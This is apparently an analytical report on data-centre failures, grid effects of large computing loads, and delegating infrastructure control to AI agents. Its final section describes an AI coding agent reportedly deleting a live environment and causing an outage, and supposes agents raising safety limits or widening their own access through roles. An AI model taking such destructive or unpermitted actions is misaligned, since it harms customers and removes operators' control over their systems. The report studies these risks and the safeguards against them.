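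The strikes may not have caused all of these disruptions, despite the timing. ADCB blamed a "region-wide IT disruption" without naming Amazon, and The National (2026) wrote that the connection was unclear. AWS's record shows that its cloud failed, but not which bank services stopped as a result.

The failure at ADCB was serious for customers who manage their wages entirely by phone, but much less serious than a complete failure of the bank would have been, because customers could still pay by card or withdraw cash. Different parts of the bank evidently depended on different systems.

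#### Could customers move?

Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its services to other regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Customers with up-to-date copies abroad could do this without waiting for building repairs. Others had to copy their data out of damaged regions first. Christian notes that laws requiring some data to stay in the country could prevent customers from keeping a backup abroad.

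Customers in Bahrain had more warning than those in the UAE. On 2 March only one of AWS's zones in Bahrain was out of action, and AWS began advising customers to copy important data elsewhere. On 23 March *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), a log from Kong, whose software routes traffic between programs, recorded rising errors in Bahrain, although customers' traffic was still flowing. A day later Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported that Amazon had confirmed further disruption.

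MongoDB's database service runs on AWS. By 26 March its customers could no longer modify their databases in Bahrain, according to the company's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). By 1 April the databases had stopped working, and customers could not move them or restore them from backups kept in Bahrain. In the UAE, by contrast, MongoDB was still urging customers to move in June.

Customers in Bahrain therefore had roughly three weeks to move their data elsewhere. A hospital that began copying its records on 2 March would probably have finished in time, but one that waited for AWS to repair the damaged zone could have lost every record it kept only in Bahrain.

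Amazon said that many of its Bahrain customers were already operating from other parts of the world. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in the first UAE zone to fail. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that most customers had moved before the losses became permanent. AWS has not said how many had not moved, or whether any of them ran essential services.

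Repairs were still unfinished in September, and AWS promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. No data-centre failure since then appears to have been as destructive.

### CrowdStrike: a worldwide failure with the data centres intact

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 spread through software that many organisations used. Microsoft estimated that the faulty update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Data centres kept their power, cooling and network connections, but many of their Windows servers crashed, as did office computers.

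A backup in another region was useful against the fire in Daejeon or the drones in the UAE, but here the backup could crash too if it ran the same security software. Computers with a different operating system were unaffected, even in the same rack as one that crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most machines that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to receive a correction. Staff often had to start each computer in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its customers' Windows machines were back online ten days later. Most of the hospital services described earlier recovered much sooner.

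### Why did some services recover faster?

The table compares the four failures. The times measure different things, so they are more useful for comparing kinds of delay than for ranking operators.

| | Virginia | Daejeon | UAE and Bahrain | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct the original problem | 2 hours 37 minutes | Weeks, to rebuild 96 systems | Unfinished after six months | 78 minutes |
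| Time until services returned | About 14.5 hours for most | 26 per cent of systems by day 13 | Overnight for at least one company that moved | Hours for many, ten days for 99 per cent of machines |
| Backup that could survive the cause | A copy running in another region | A standby server at another site, which few systems had | A copy in another region | A machine without the faulty update |
| Problem with operators' or customers' tools | Some internal tools and the support site failed | NIRS lost its own inventory of systems | Customers' management tools failed for most of a day | Staff could not repair many machines remotely |
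| Permanent loss of data | None reported | 858 terabytes of officials' files | Data held only in Bahrain or in one UAE zone | Little reported |

#### Independent backups

Whether a backup is independent depends on the cause of the failure. AWS's zones in the UAE had separate buildings and power supplies, which was enough when one caught fire, but they shared a control plane and were exposed to the same war. To survive all four of these failures, a company would need a copy in another country, a way to run it without the damaged region, and some machines that do not install the same updates at the same time.

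Few organisations would pay for all of that for every system, so it makes more sense to start with the systems people need within hours. A hospital might keep a running copy of its patient records abroad, if the law allows, and accept that its staff training portal will be unavailable for a week.

#### Tools that fail with the system

Engineers in Virginia had to repair some of their own tools before they could continue the main repair. They had these tools working by 1:15 a.m., almost an hour and a half into the outage. Customers also had trouble asking for help. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but a system that checks account details returned incorrect results, so the site blocked legitimate users until 2:40 a.m.

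When AWS advised customers in the UAE to move their computing elsewhere, they needed its management console, the website through which they control their machines. AWS reported on 2 March that the loss of the second zone had disrupted both the console and the command-line tools that do the same job. The console was working again about 22 hours later, with errors on some pages. A customer whose emergency plan was to log in and start machines elsewhere could have lost most of a day.

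The Daejeon fire also took down the system that held NIRS's inventory, so for almost two weeks the government measured its recovery against an incomplete list. When staff restored the inventory in October, the official number of affected systems rose from 647 to 709. A printed list, kept elsewhere and updated monthly, would have cost very little.

#### Restart time and repair time

In Virginia, correcting the fault took less than a fifth of the outage. Most of the delay came from other systems that had fallen behind while DynamoDB was unavailable and then became overloaded when it returned. Engineers had to slow the recovery by limiting requests so that it could finish.

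A smaller AWS fault in Tokyo on 11 November 2026 followed a similar course. Engineers stopped the initial errors after three hours, but connection problems then affected new machines, and some existing ones with changed network settings, for almost three more hours. Again, machines that customers did not change kept running.

A restart can also be slow when nothing is overloaded. Staff had to restart Daejeon's undamaged systems in an order determined by how they were connected, and some systems needed a part that no longer existed. In the CrowdStrike case, the work was simple, but staff had to repeat it on a very large number of machines.

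The Gulf failures were different because repairs were too slow to help most customers, whose outages lasted until they restarted their services elsewhere. How long that took depended mostly on decisions they had made before the war, such as where they kept their backups and whether they had ever practised using them.

Anyone considering switching off a data centre in an emergency should therefore plan for the restart as well as the stop. A planned shutdown has some advantages over these failures, since operators can save data and move urgent services first. However, the 551 systems in Daejeon show that undamaged machines may not be useful again as soon as the power returns.

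### How much did the failures cost?

Estimates of the losses are much less reliable than the recovery times, and they count different things. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, put insured losses from the Virginia outage at between $38 million and $581 million. This range excludes uninsured losses, and many policies pay only after an outage has lasted several hours.

The figure of £650 million given earlier for British companies is for a hypothetical 24-hour outage in Virginia. Scaling it down to 14 and a half hours would not give the cost of the real outage in October 2025, because many machines kept working and a shop that cannot take an order in the morning may still receive it in the afternoon.

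Parametrix, the insurer behind that scenario, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of this. Parametrix has a commercial interest, but the gap between total and insured losses is plausible, so CyberCube's figures for Virginia could be far below the full cost.

Tech Newsday put the Gulf charges that AWS waived for March at about $150 million. That figure excludes the cost of rebuilding the sites and the losses of customers whose data is gone. The cost of the Daejeon failure is even harder to estimate, because a government does not lose sales when people cannot file a complaint or read a law. The cost of the missing G-Drive files will depend on how many of them officials can recreate from emails, paper copies and memory.

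## How do data centres and the electricity grid affect each other?

Data centres need a steady supply of electricity, and the grid depends on steady demand from its largest customers. A fault on one power line can make many data centres switch to their own batteries and generators at the same moment, leaving the grid with more electricity than its remaining customers are using. This happened in Virginia in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The largest of these events was more than twice the size of the others, but none caused a blackout. The same problem would arise if a government or company tried to shut down many AI sites at once.

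### Why supply and demand have to match

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as customers are using at every moment. Operators can see whether the two match from the grid's frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. The frequency should be 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe.

The grid's frequency depends on how fast its large generators spin. If a power station fails, the remaining generators have to supply more power than their turbines provide. The extra energy comes from their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If a large customer disconnects, the turbines push just as hard against less resistance, so the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

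Losing 1,500 MW of demand therefore disturbs the grid about as much as losing a 1,500 MW power station, but in the opposite direction. Operators have much more practice with power station failures, and keep spare generation ready for them. When demand disappears, they need generators that can quickly reduce their output. POWER Magazine points out that generators already at their minimum output cannot go lower. Voltage also rises on lines that suddenly carry less power, and operators have to lower it separately.

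### The Virginia disconnections

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, investigated the first large case. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024. Automatic equipment cut the power to the line, then repeatedly tried to restore it in case the fault had cleared. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

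About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid, all of it from data centres. The electricity company's equipment had not disconnected any of them. Their own controls had moved them to backup power, as their owners intended, and the way those controls work explains why so much demand stayed away:

1. Sites with the usual battery backup switch to it during a dip and return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers.
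2. Some sites also count the dips. Typically, three within a minute make the site move to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects it by hand.
3. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that point and did not return for hours.

Some sites use a spinning flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries. After a single voltage dip, these sites usually stay off the grid until someone reconnects them.

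The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which support voltage when demand is high. NERC concluded that neither reached a dangerous level. It was more concerned that operators had not expected the loss, and that a larger one could follow.

A larger event followed on the morning of 22 July 2026. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* gives the account of PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, and of Dominion Energy, the local electricity company. A mechanical failure took a line in northern Virginia out of service, and data centres using 2,970 MW began to disconnect. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by almost 4 per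 cent, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The two disconnections add up to slightly more than this, perhaps because some sites had already reconnected.

PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; NERC's standards allow 30. The second wave is still worrying because it shows that when some data centres disconnect, they can cause others to do the same. A PJM official said the sites were disconnecting too early, since the grid's own protection had cleared the fault correctly. But their owners have some reason to be cautious, because switching to backup power unnecessarily uses a little fuel, while staying connected through a bad voltage dip could crash a hospital's database.

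### How fast would the frequency change?

Engineers can estimate how fast the frequency starts to change after a sudden loss:

**Rate of change = (lost load × nominal frequency) ÷ (2 × inertia constant × online capacity)**

The inertia constant measures how much energy the spinning machines store. A constant of 4 seconds means they could supply their full rated output for 4 seconds from their rotation alone. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics and normally add little inertia, so a grid that relies on them tends to have a lower constant.

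Suppose a grid has 100 gigawatts (GW) of capacity online, an inertia constant of 4 seconds and a frequency of 60 Hz. Losing 1.5 GW changes the frequency by 1.5 × 60 ÷ (2 × 4 × 100), or about 0.11 Hz per second. Losing 15 GW changes it by about 1.1 Hz per second. The table also shows how long the frequency would take to reach two important levels if nothing slowed the change.

| Load lost | Rate of change | Time to reach 60.5 Hz | Time to reach 61.8 Hz |
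|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW, as in July 2024 | 0.11 Hz per second | 4.4 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 3.8 GW, as in July 2026 | 0.29 Hz per second | 1.8 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| 15 GW, hypothetical | 1.1 Hz per second | 0.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

On the grid that covers the eastern United States, large power stations must be able to run indefinitely at just under 60.5 Hz. Above that level, their protective equipment may disconnect them after a delay that shortens as the frequency rises. At 61.8 Hz, it may disconnect them at once to prevent turbine damage.

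If the frequency rises by 0.11 Hz per second, automatic controls called governors have time to reduce the turbines' power, and the frequency would probably stay far below 60.5 Hz. At 1.1 Hz per second, the governors may act too late. If many power stations then disconnect together, the grid can go from having too much electricity to having too little. When the frequency falls to about 59.5 Hz, other relays start cutting off neighbourhoods to protect the rest of the grid. A hospital in one of those neighbourhoods would have to use its own generators.

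Some relays disconnect generators when the grid's frequency changes too fast. Many small generators in Britain used to disconnect at 0.125 Hz per second, because a change that fast could mean they were cut off from the main grid. Britain has since raised the usual setting to 1 Hz per second, and the change must last for half a second. A loss that changed the frequency by 1.1 Hz per second could still trigger these relays.

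The example exaggerates the danger in Virginia because PJM's grid is part of the much larger eastern grid, whose generators all share the disturbance. This helps to explain why the frequency rose by less than 0.05 Hz in 2024. The example fits Texas better, because its grid is mostly separate from neighbouring grids.

If all the largest data centres in PJM's area disconnected at once, the grid would not yet lose 15 GW of demand. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) puts demand from large computing sites there at about 10 GW, but forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030.

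### Why demand from AI training rises and falls

An ordinary data centre's power demand changes fairly smoothly, because when one of its many programs finishes, others are still running. But the chips in a large training run work in step. They all calculate at nearly full power, then many wait while they exchange results, and power use drops. This can repeat every few seconds or faster.

Demand can also fall when the chips pause to save a copy of the model, and it falls much further if the run crashes. Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that the power use of the whole data centre could jump by tens of megawatts in an instant when they trained Llama 3 on tens of thousands of GPUs. The largest sites now have many times more chips. If a site used 500 MW while calculating and 40 per cent less while exchanging results, its demand would repeatedly swing by 200 MW, about as much as a small city uses.

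Repeated changes in power demand can do more harm than a single change of the same size, because grids and turbine shafts have natural rhythms. Changes that match one of these rhythms can make a small movement grow, as well-timed pushes do for a child on a swing. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that computing sites have already caused significant oscillations within seconds, too fast for operators to respond.

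Developers can smooth a data centre's electricity demand in several ways. Batteries or capacitors at the site can supply the peaks. Software can limit how quickly the chips increase their power use, or give waiting chips meaningless calculations so that their power use doesn't drop. These calculations waste electricity but need little new equipment.

Running a finished model for users usually causes smaller swings in power demand, because the requests arrive at different times. Demand still rises and falls with the working day, but operators can forecast that.

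### Who controls a flexible schedule?

Developers can also help the grid by changing when and where they run computing work. They can pause a training run during the hottest hour of a summer afternoon, or move less urgent work to another region. This can reduce the need for power stations that run only a few hours a year. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from the company Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by a quarter for three hours during a period of high demand. The cluster was tiny by current standards, but the method could probably work at larger sites with enough work that can wait.

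Whoever controls the schedule then controls a large source of demand that can change quickly. That could be the AI developer, a cloud provider, a separate energy company or, if people have delegated the job, an AI agent. A scheduler that pauses 3 GW of work in the same second has about the same effect on the grid as the Virginia data centres had in 2026. Restarting all that work at once would resemble the sudden failure of several power stations.

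Scheduling software could make many data centres stop and start together without anyone intending it. If several sites use the same software, and it pauses work whenever the price of electricity passes a certain level, they might all stop at that price, push the price down and then restart together. A person or AI agent could also cause such a swing deliberately, when the grid was already short of reserves. There appears to be no public case of an AI system doing so.

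Some fairly simple limits would reduce the risk. A scheduler could be limited to changing demand by a few megawatts per minute, with a separate device enforcing the limit. Neighbouring sites could also wait different lengths of time before responding to the same signal. These limits would slow the sites' response in a real shortage, so operators would need a way to override them.

### What NERC and federal regulators have done

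NERC's first step, in September 2025, was to send grid companies recommendations on connecting and operating large loads and ask what they were already doing. NERC (2026) concluded from their answers that data centres and similar loads posed significant risks that needed immediate action. In January, NERC (2026) published a separate review of cryptocurrency mines that described similar losses of demand after routine faults.

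On 4 May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It lists seven "essential actions", which ask grid companies to:

- collect detailed data on how each computing site behaves, including how fast its demand can change and whether it trains AI models or runs them;
- study how much demand the grid could lose at once;
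- review a site again when it grows or changes its use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training;
- test a site before it starts operating;
- work with its owner so that it can stay connected through ordinary faults;
- install devices that record its behaviour during faults;
- set up direct communication with the site, and give it instructions in an emergency.

Grid companies had to reply to the alert, but they face no penalty if they don't carry out the actions it called for. The alert did not go to data centre owners, who were not subject to NERC's standards.

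The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, decided that voluntary deadlines were not enough. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order of 16 July, gave NERC until 31 December to submit its first binding standards for computing sites. The much larger Virginia event happened six days after the order.

The draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

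NERC's first standards will not solve the main problem in Virginia. A PJM engineer said in August that they would leave out "ride-through" requirements, which set the dips in voltage and changes in frequency that a site must withstand without disconnecting. NERC expects to add these in 2027. PJM has proposed its own ride-through requirements for sites of 50 MW or more, which would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing sites at least a year to comply. PJM believes these requirements would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event. This seems likely, because most of the sites disconnected during a routine fault that they might have been able to withstand.

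### Who has to use less in a shortage?

Ride-through rules keep data centres connected to the grid during a fault. Curtailment rules require data centres and other large customers to use less electricity during a shortage.

In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, a law that applies to electricity customers that can use 75 MW or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 need equipment that lets the local electricity company reduce or cut their supply when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to order blackouts. Earlier in an emergency, ERCOT can tell large sites with enough backup generation to run their generators or reduce their demand. The law also provides for a voluntary scheme that pays large customers to use less.

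A data centre that switches to its own generators reduces demand on the grid, and its computers can keep running. An order under the Texas law would therefore not necessarily stop an AI system. A site without backup generation would have to stop some of its work. The law exempts certain industrial customers for whom a power cut would be dangerous, but the exemption may not cover a data centre just because it holds a distant hospital's records. The hospital would then depend on the site's generators, or on a copy of its records elsewhere.

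PJM has found it harder to introduce a similar rule. It wanted to be able to curtail large customers that had not brought matching new power generation. FERC rejected most of this plan in October 2026, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Texas has more freedom because its grid is largely outside FERC's authority.

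### The British plan covers car chargers, not AI chips

Britain plans to regulate companies that remotely control 300 MW or more of electrical load from "energy smart appliances". *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation by the British energy department (DESNZ), lists these as electric vehicles and their chargers, electric heating, batteries, and the software that manages many small devices as one power plant. The list does not include the computers in a data centre. Scheduling 1 GW of AI training would therefore not by itself bring a company under the rules, though controlling large batteries at data centres might.

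The 300 MW threshold is based on the greatest load a company could control, not the load it normally uses. Just over 6,000 public car chargers of 50 kilowatts each would be enough to reach it. The department chose the figure with Britain's grid operator because misuse of that much load could affect a grid that was already under strain. In the government's hypothetical example, an attacker disables the systems of a company controlling 500 MW, causing a sudden drop in demand.

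Companies above the threshold would have to protect their systems against attack and report serious incidents. The government expected 8 to 22 companies to qualify in the first year. In June 2026 it expected the bill containing these rules to become law in spring 2027, and proposed giving companies until the end of 2029 to meet its detailed security profile.

The reasoning behind the threshold applies equally to computing, because the grid responds to a sudden loss of 300 MW in the same way whether it comes from car chargers or GPUs. Data centre owners usually control their equipment on site, whereas companies that manage car chargers do so over the internet. This difference shrinks when remote software decides when and where AI work runs.

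### Shutting down many AI sites

Four of the five largest AI sites in the earlier table are in the eastern grid's area. Epoch AI estimates that their computers use about 3.6 GW, and cooling and other overheads bring the total to 4.3 to 5.4 GW. Switching off all four in the same second could remove somewhat more demand than the Virginia event of 2026, although some of their power may come from on-site generators rather than the grid. The eastern grid would probably cope on a normal day. A shutdown that included hundreds of smaller sites, or one in 2030, could be far more dangerous.

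An emergency shutdown of many AI sites would therefore have to follow a sequence agreed with grid operators. If they removed 15 GW of demand in five blocks of 3 GW, ten minutes apart, the last block would go 40 minutes after the first. The ten-minute interval is only slightly longer than PJM needed to recover in July 2026, and operators might need more time on a mild night, when less generation is running and more of it is already near its minimum output. They would also want to spread each block over several areas to limit the rise in voltage.

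Stopping the software instead of cutting the power would still cause a sudden drop in electricity demand, because idle chips use much less power than busy ones. To avoid this, a data centre could stop the AI model immediately but keep its chips busy with meaningless calculations, then reduce these gradually as the grid operator reduced generation. This would only work if people still controlled the software on the chips. If they had to cut the power to stop the AI system, the time needed to reduce generation would limit how fast they could safely do it.

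Grid operators would need a list of the sites, with each site's normal demand, how quickly it could reduce that demand, and a 24-hour phone contact. In its May alert, NERC asks for much of this information, but for ordinary grid emergencies and on a voluntary basis. The same list would help with the restart. Operators would have to reconnect the sites gradually, because NERC warns that large sites can also disturb the balance of supply and demand if they reconnect too quickly.

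## How much of the running of data centres has been handed to AI?

AI software already does some of the routine work of running large data centres without a person approving each action. It adjusts cooling equipment, predicts demand and helps to choose a server for each program. Newer AI agents can investigate faults and change live systems. The agents that AWS and Microsoft sell need a person's approval for each change by default, but Microsoft's customers can turn off this requirement. These are all forms of delegated control, which is authority over computing that people have deliberately given to an AI system.

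The table shows the usual arrangement for five tasks at the largest cloud companies and their customers. Smaller operators may have delegated much less.

| Task | What the AI can change | What limits it | Does a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Settings of pumps, fans and chillers | Safety limits in the site's own controls | Not where the software has direct control, as at Google |
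| Placing workloads | Which server runs a program | Each server's capacity and the scheduler's other rules | No, but engineers choose the rule or model |
| Predicting demand | How many machines are ready, and when | A minimum and maximum that people set | No |
| Finding and repairing faults | Many settings of a customer's cloud systems | Permissions and blocked commands | Yes by default, but optional on Azure |
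| Writing and deploying code | Programs, and files that define machines and networks | Tests, code review and the engineer's permissions | Usually, but some engineers have skipped a second approval |

### Cooling, scheduling and forecasting

AI is well suited to controlling cooling because the equipment has too many combinations of settings for engineers to test them all. Ilager, Muralidhar and Buyya (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)Centric Management of Resources in Modern Distributed Computing Systems*, give the example of ten machines with ten settings each, which have ten billion possible combinations. A model trained on a site's past readings can estimate how much energy an untried combination would use.

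Google announced in 2016 that this method had cut the energy it used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. At first, staff applied the model's recommendations themselves. In 2018 Google let the software apply them directly, but the site's ordinary controls checked each instruction against safety limits, and operators could take back control at any time. Ilager and colleagues point out that a system that learns by trial and error may begin with poor or even random choices. Safety limits matter because such a choice about a chiller could overheat a server room.

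The amount of cooling a room needs also depends on where the computing happens. In *Energy and Thermal-aware Resource Management of Cloud Data Centres*, Ilager and Buyya (2021) explain that giving servers more work can create hot spots, which cost more to cool. They recommend managing computing and cooling together. This could save energy, but a mistake in the shared system could affect both.

Microsoft built an early prediction system for Azure called Resource Control, also known as Resource Central. It supplies predictions about customers' workloads to the software that manages Azure's servers. These predictions influence the software's decisions but do not replace its rules.

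Google predicts how long each virtual machine will run. In an example from Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, a new machine is expected to run for about five hours. If it is still running after one day, it is expected to last another four days, and after seven days, another ten. The estimate rises because many machines stop early, so one that is still running is probably a long-running type. Google's scheduler, Borg, tries to put machines that should finish at about the same time on the same server, which leaves more servers empty for large jobs or maintenance. A wrong prediction wastes server space but does not delete customer data.

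Google has also used AI to write a scheduling rule. Its AlphaEvolve system uses language models to write many versions of a program, then tests them and develops the best ones further. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Borg had used one of the resulting rules for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule is ordinary code that engineers can read and test, and it does not rewrite itself while it runs.

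Forecasts of demand help cloud customers start extra machines before they are needed. A simple rule starts them only when the existing machines are already busy, so users have to wait. If the customer has set a minimum and maximum number of machines, a bad forecast can still waste money or slow the service, but it cannot push the number outside those limits.

Even a narrow system can make important decisions, such as which customers lose capacity when a data centre is overloaded. Ilager and colleagues note that a complex model may not give a satisfactory reason for choosing one customer over another. A hospital that relies on the data centre would want its priority settled in advance.

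### Agents that find and repair faults

The operations agents now on sale can do much more than these systems, because they can choose from a wide range of commands. AWS DevOps Agent, which AWS's latest documentation calls AWS Ops Agent, investigates alarms by reading a customer's logs, measurements and recent code changes. On 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, it gained the ability to change customers' systems. This ability is off by default, and a customer who turns it on must also give the agent a role (a set of permissions).

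Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature on demonstration systems. A repair works as follows:

1. The agent investigates the fault and proposes a plan.
2. It asks an operator to approve each change.
3. AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and the resources involved.
4. The change goes ahead only if the customer's role allows it and AWS includes the operation in its list of supported actions.

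AWS blocks the agent from some operations even if the agent's role allows them and the operator approves. The agent cannot delete machines or databases, for example, or change the permission boundaries that restrict it.

In one of Takayama's tests, a missing firewall rule prevented an application from reaching its database. The agent proposed restoring the rule but could not do so because AWS's list did not include that operation. In another test, the agent needed to add a network route. Takayama pressed "Approve", the agent added the route and the application recovered.

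The standard role allows far more than any one repair needs. It permits almost everything except managing identities, accounts and credentials, although AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) describes its purpose as making changes that an operator has approved. A customer who uses this role therefore relies on AWS's software to block unapproved changes. Writing a narrower role gives the customer a second safeguard if that software fails.

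AWS is still expanding the agent. AWS's *Document history* records that the agent became available in a US government cloud region in November 2026. Documentation added on 2 December describes how operators can run a repair plan one stage at a time, stop it or reverse its changes.

Microsoft's equivalent, Azure SRE Agent, can run almost any command that an engineer could type into Azure's command-line tool. Microsoft blocks commands that delete things or open Azure's store of passwords and keys. A new agent has no access until the customer assigns it resources, and then it can normally only read them. If it needs to make a change, an administrator can lend it their own permissions for that operation.

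Customers can give the agent lasting permission to make changes and choose how it uses that permission. In "Review" mode it proposes a change and waits for approval, while in "Autonomous" mode it acts immediately. Microsoft gives the example of an application that is running out of memory at 3:47 a.m. The agent checks for recent updates, finds that a restart solved a similar problem before, and, depending on the mode, asks the engineer on duty or restarts the application itself.

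Other defaults are less cautious. The agent's outbound network access is unrestricted, a setting that Microsoft recommends only for short-lived development or test systems without sensitive data. Even at the "Reader" level, the agent can close alerts and update monitoring settings. If the agent closed the wrong alert, staff could miss a fault.

Microsoft announced previews of connections from its Azure SRE Agent to AWS and Google Cloud at its 2026 Ignite conference. These let one agent follow a fault from an application on Azure to a database on AWS. The Google Cloud connections start with read access. If a bank kept its backup in a second cloud and let the same agent make changes in both clouds, the backup would be less independent.

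Both agents work on the systems that customers rent. They do not control the provider's chillers or physical servers, and it is unclear how many customers let the agents make changes.

### Writing and deploying code

Infrastructure code is a set of files that describe the machines, networks and permissions a system should have. Deployment software reads the files and makes the real system match them. A short edit to the files can therefore add, alter or remove many machines at once.

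AI tools now write and check this code. AWS's agent can build and run a proposed change in a separate test environment. According to AWS, it also uses formal proofs to assess whether a change would give an application more permissions than it needs. It then recommends whether to deploy the change. These checks could catch many mistakes, but only if engineers run their changes through them.

### The Amazon outage of December 2025

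In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on the cloud, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The failure was minor compared with the AWS outage in Virginia two months earlier, but it is a useful case because an AI agent was involved and Amazon publicly disputed the agent's role.

The Financial Times reported on the interruption in February 2026, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter said it lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. They said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the existing system. Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the usual approval from a second person was not required in this case.

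Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that the event did not affect computing, storage or databases. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to live systems.

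Amazon and the newspaper's sources agree that an AI tool was involved and that the permissions were too broad. In its reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts without establishing which is correct.

Amazon is right that permissions made the outage possible. With narrower permissions, the deletion would have failed, and a second engineer might have stopped it. But permissions do not explain why the AI tool chose such a drastic repair. Although an engineer might have made the same choice, Amazon has not published evidence that one would have, so its statement that the tool's involvement was a "coincidence" is hard to accept. The facts better support the explanation that the tool made a poor choice and human-set permissions let it take effect.

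This conclusion could change if Amazon published its internal review. If an engineer saw the proposed deletion and approved it, "user error" would be a much better description. The tool's judgement would matter more if Kiro deleted the environment without asking. One senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro did not ask but does not prove it.

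The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements may be compatible if the incident affected only an internal system.

#### Bad advice that a person followed

A dispute in March 2026 concerned Amazon's shopping website rather than AWS. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. An internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was removed before a meeting about the incidents.

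Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A person made the final decision, but that did not prevent the mistake. Human approval works best when the person can check the proposal against something other than the AI's own explanation.

### Working within limits and changing them

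A cooling system that works within fixed limits solves a problem of this kind:

**Choose the settings that use the least energy, while keeping the room at or below 27°C.**

The software can choose pump speeds and water temperatures, but it cannot set the 27°C limit. If the software predicts poorly, a separate controller can reject its instruction or return to safe settings. Engineers can test the system at the edge of the permitted range.

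An agent with access to the controller's configuration could raise the temperature limit from 27°C to 35°C. It might do this to save energy, to silence an alarm or because an old document gave the wrong number. The room would then become too hot while every automatic check still passed. A limit therefore protects the site only if the agent cannot change it without someone else's approval.

Agents can sometimes widen their own access indirectly. For example, an agent that cannot read patient records might be able to start a new machine, give it a role that can, and read the records through that machine. AWS blocks its agent from passing on roles in this way. Azure's agent has a command that grants permissions to users and programs, but it can use the command only if its own role allows this. Azure's ordinary "Contributor" role does not.

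Infrastructure code creates a similar problem when the same files define a system and the permissions of the agent that maintains it, because a change to those files could give the agent more authority. Companies can keep the permissions in separate files that the agent cannot edit. This reduces the risk of delegating control, though some AI systems have acted outside the permissions they were given.

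A ban on deletion is useful, but an agent could still cause an outage by stopping a machine, removing its network connection or reducing its capacity too far. These changes are easier to reverse than a deletion, as long as staff can still reach the controls.

### Could staff manage without the AI?

The realistic alternative to AI scheduling is older software, because people could not place every program on Google's servers by hand. Google Research describes its lifetime predictions as a "non-invasive" addition to an existing scoring system, so Borg should still work without them but waste more space. Without the AlphaEvolve rule, Google would lose about 0.7 per cent of capacity. Cooling systems can also return to conventional controls if engineers keep those controls in working order, though they would use more energy.

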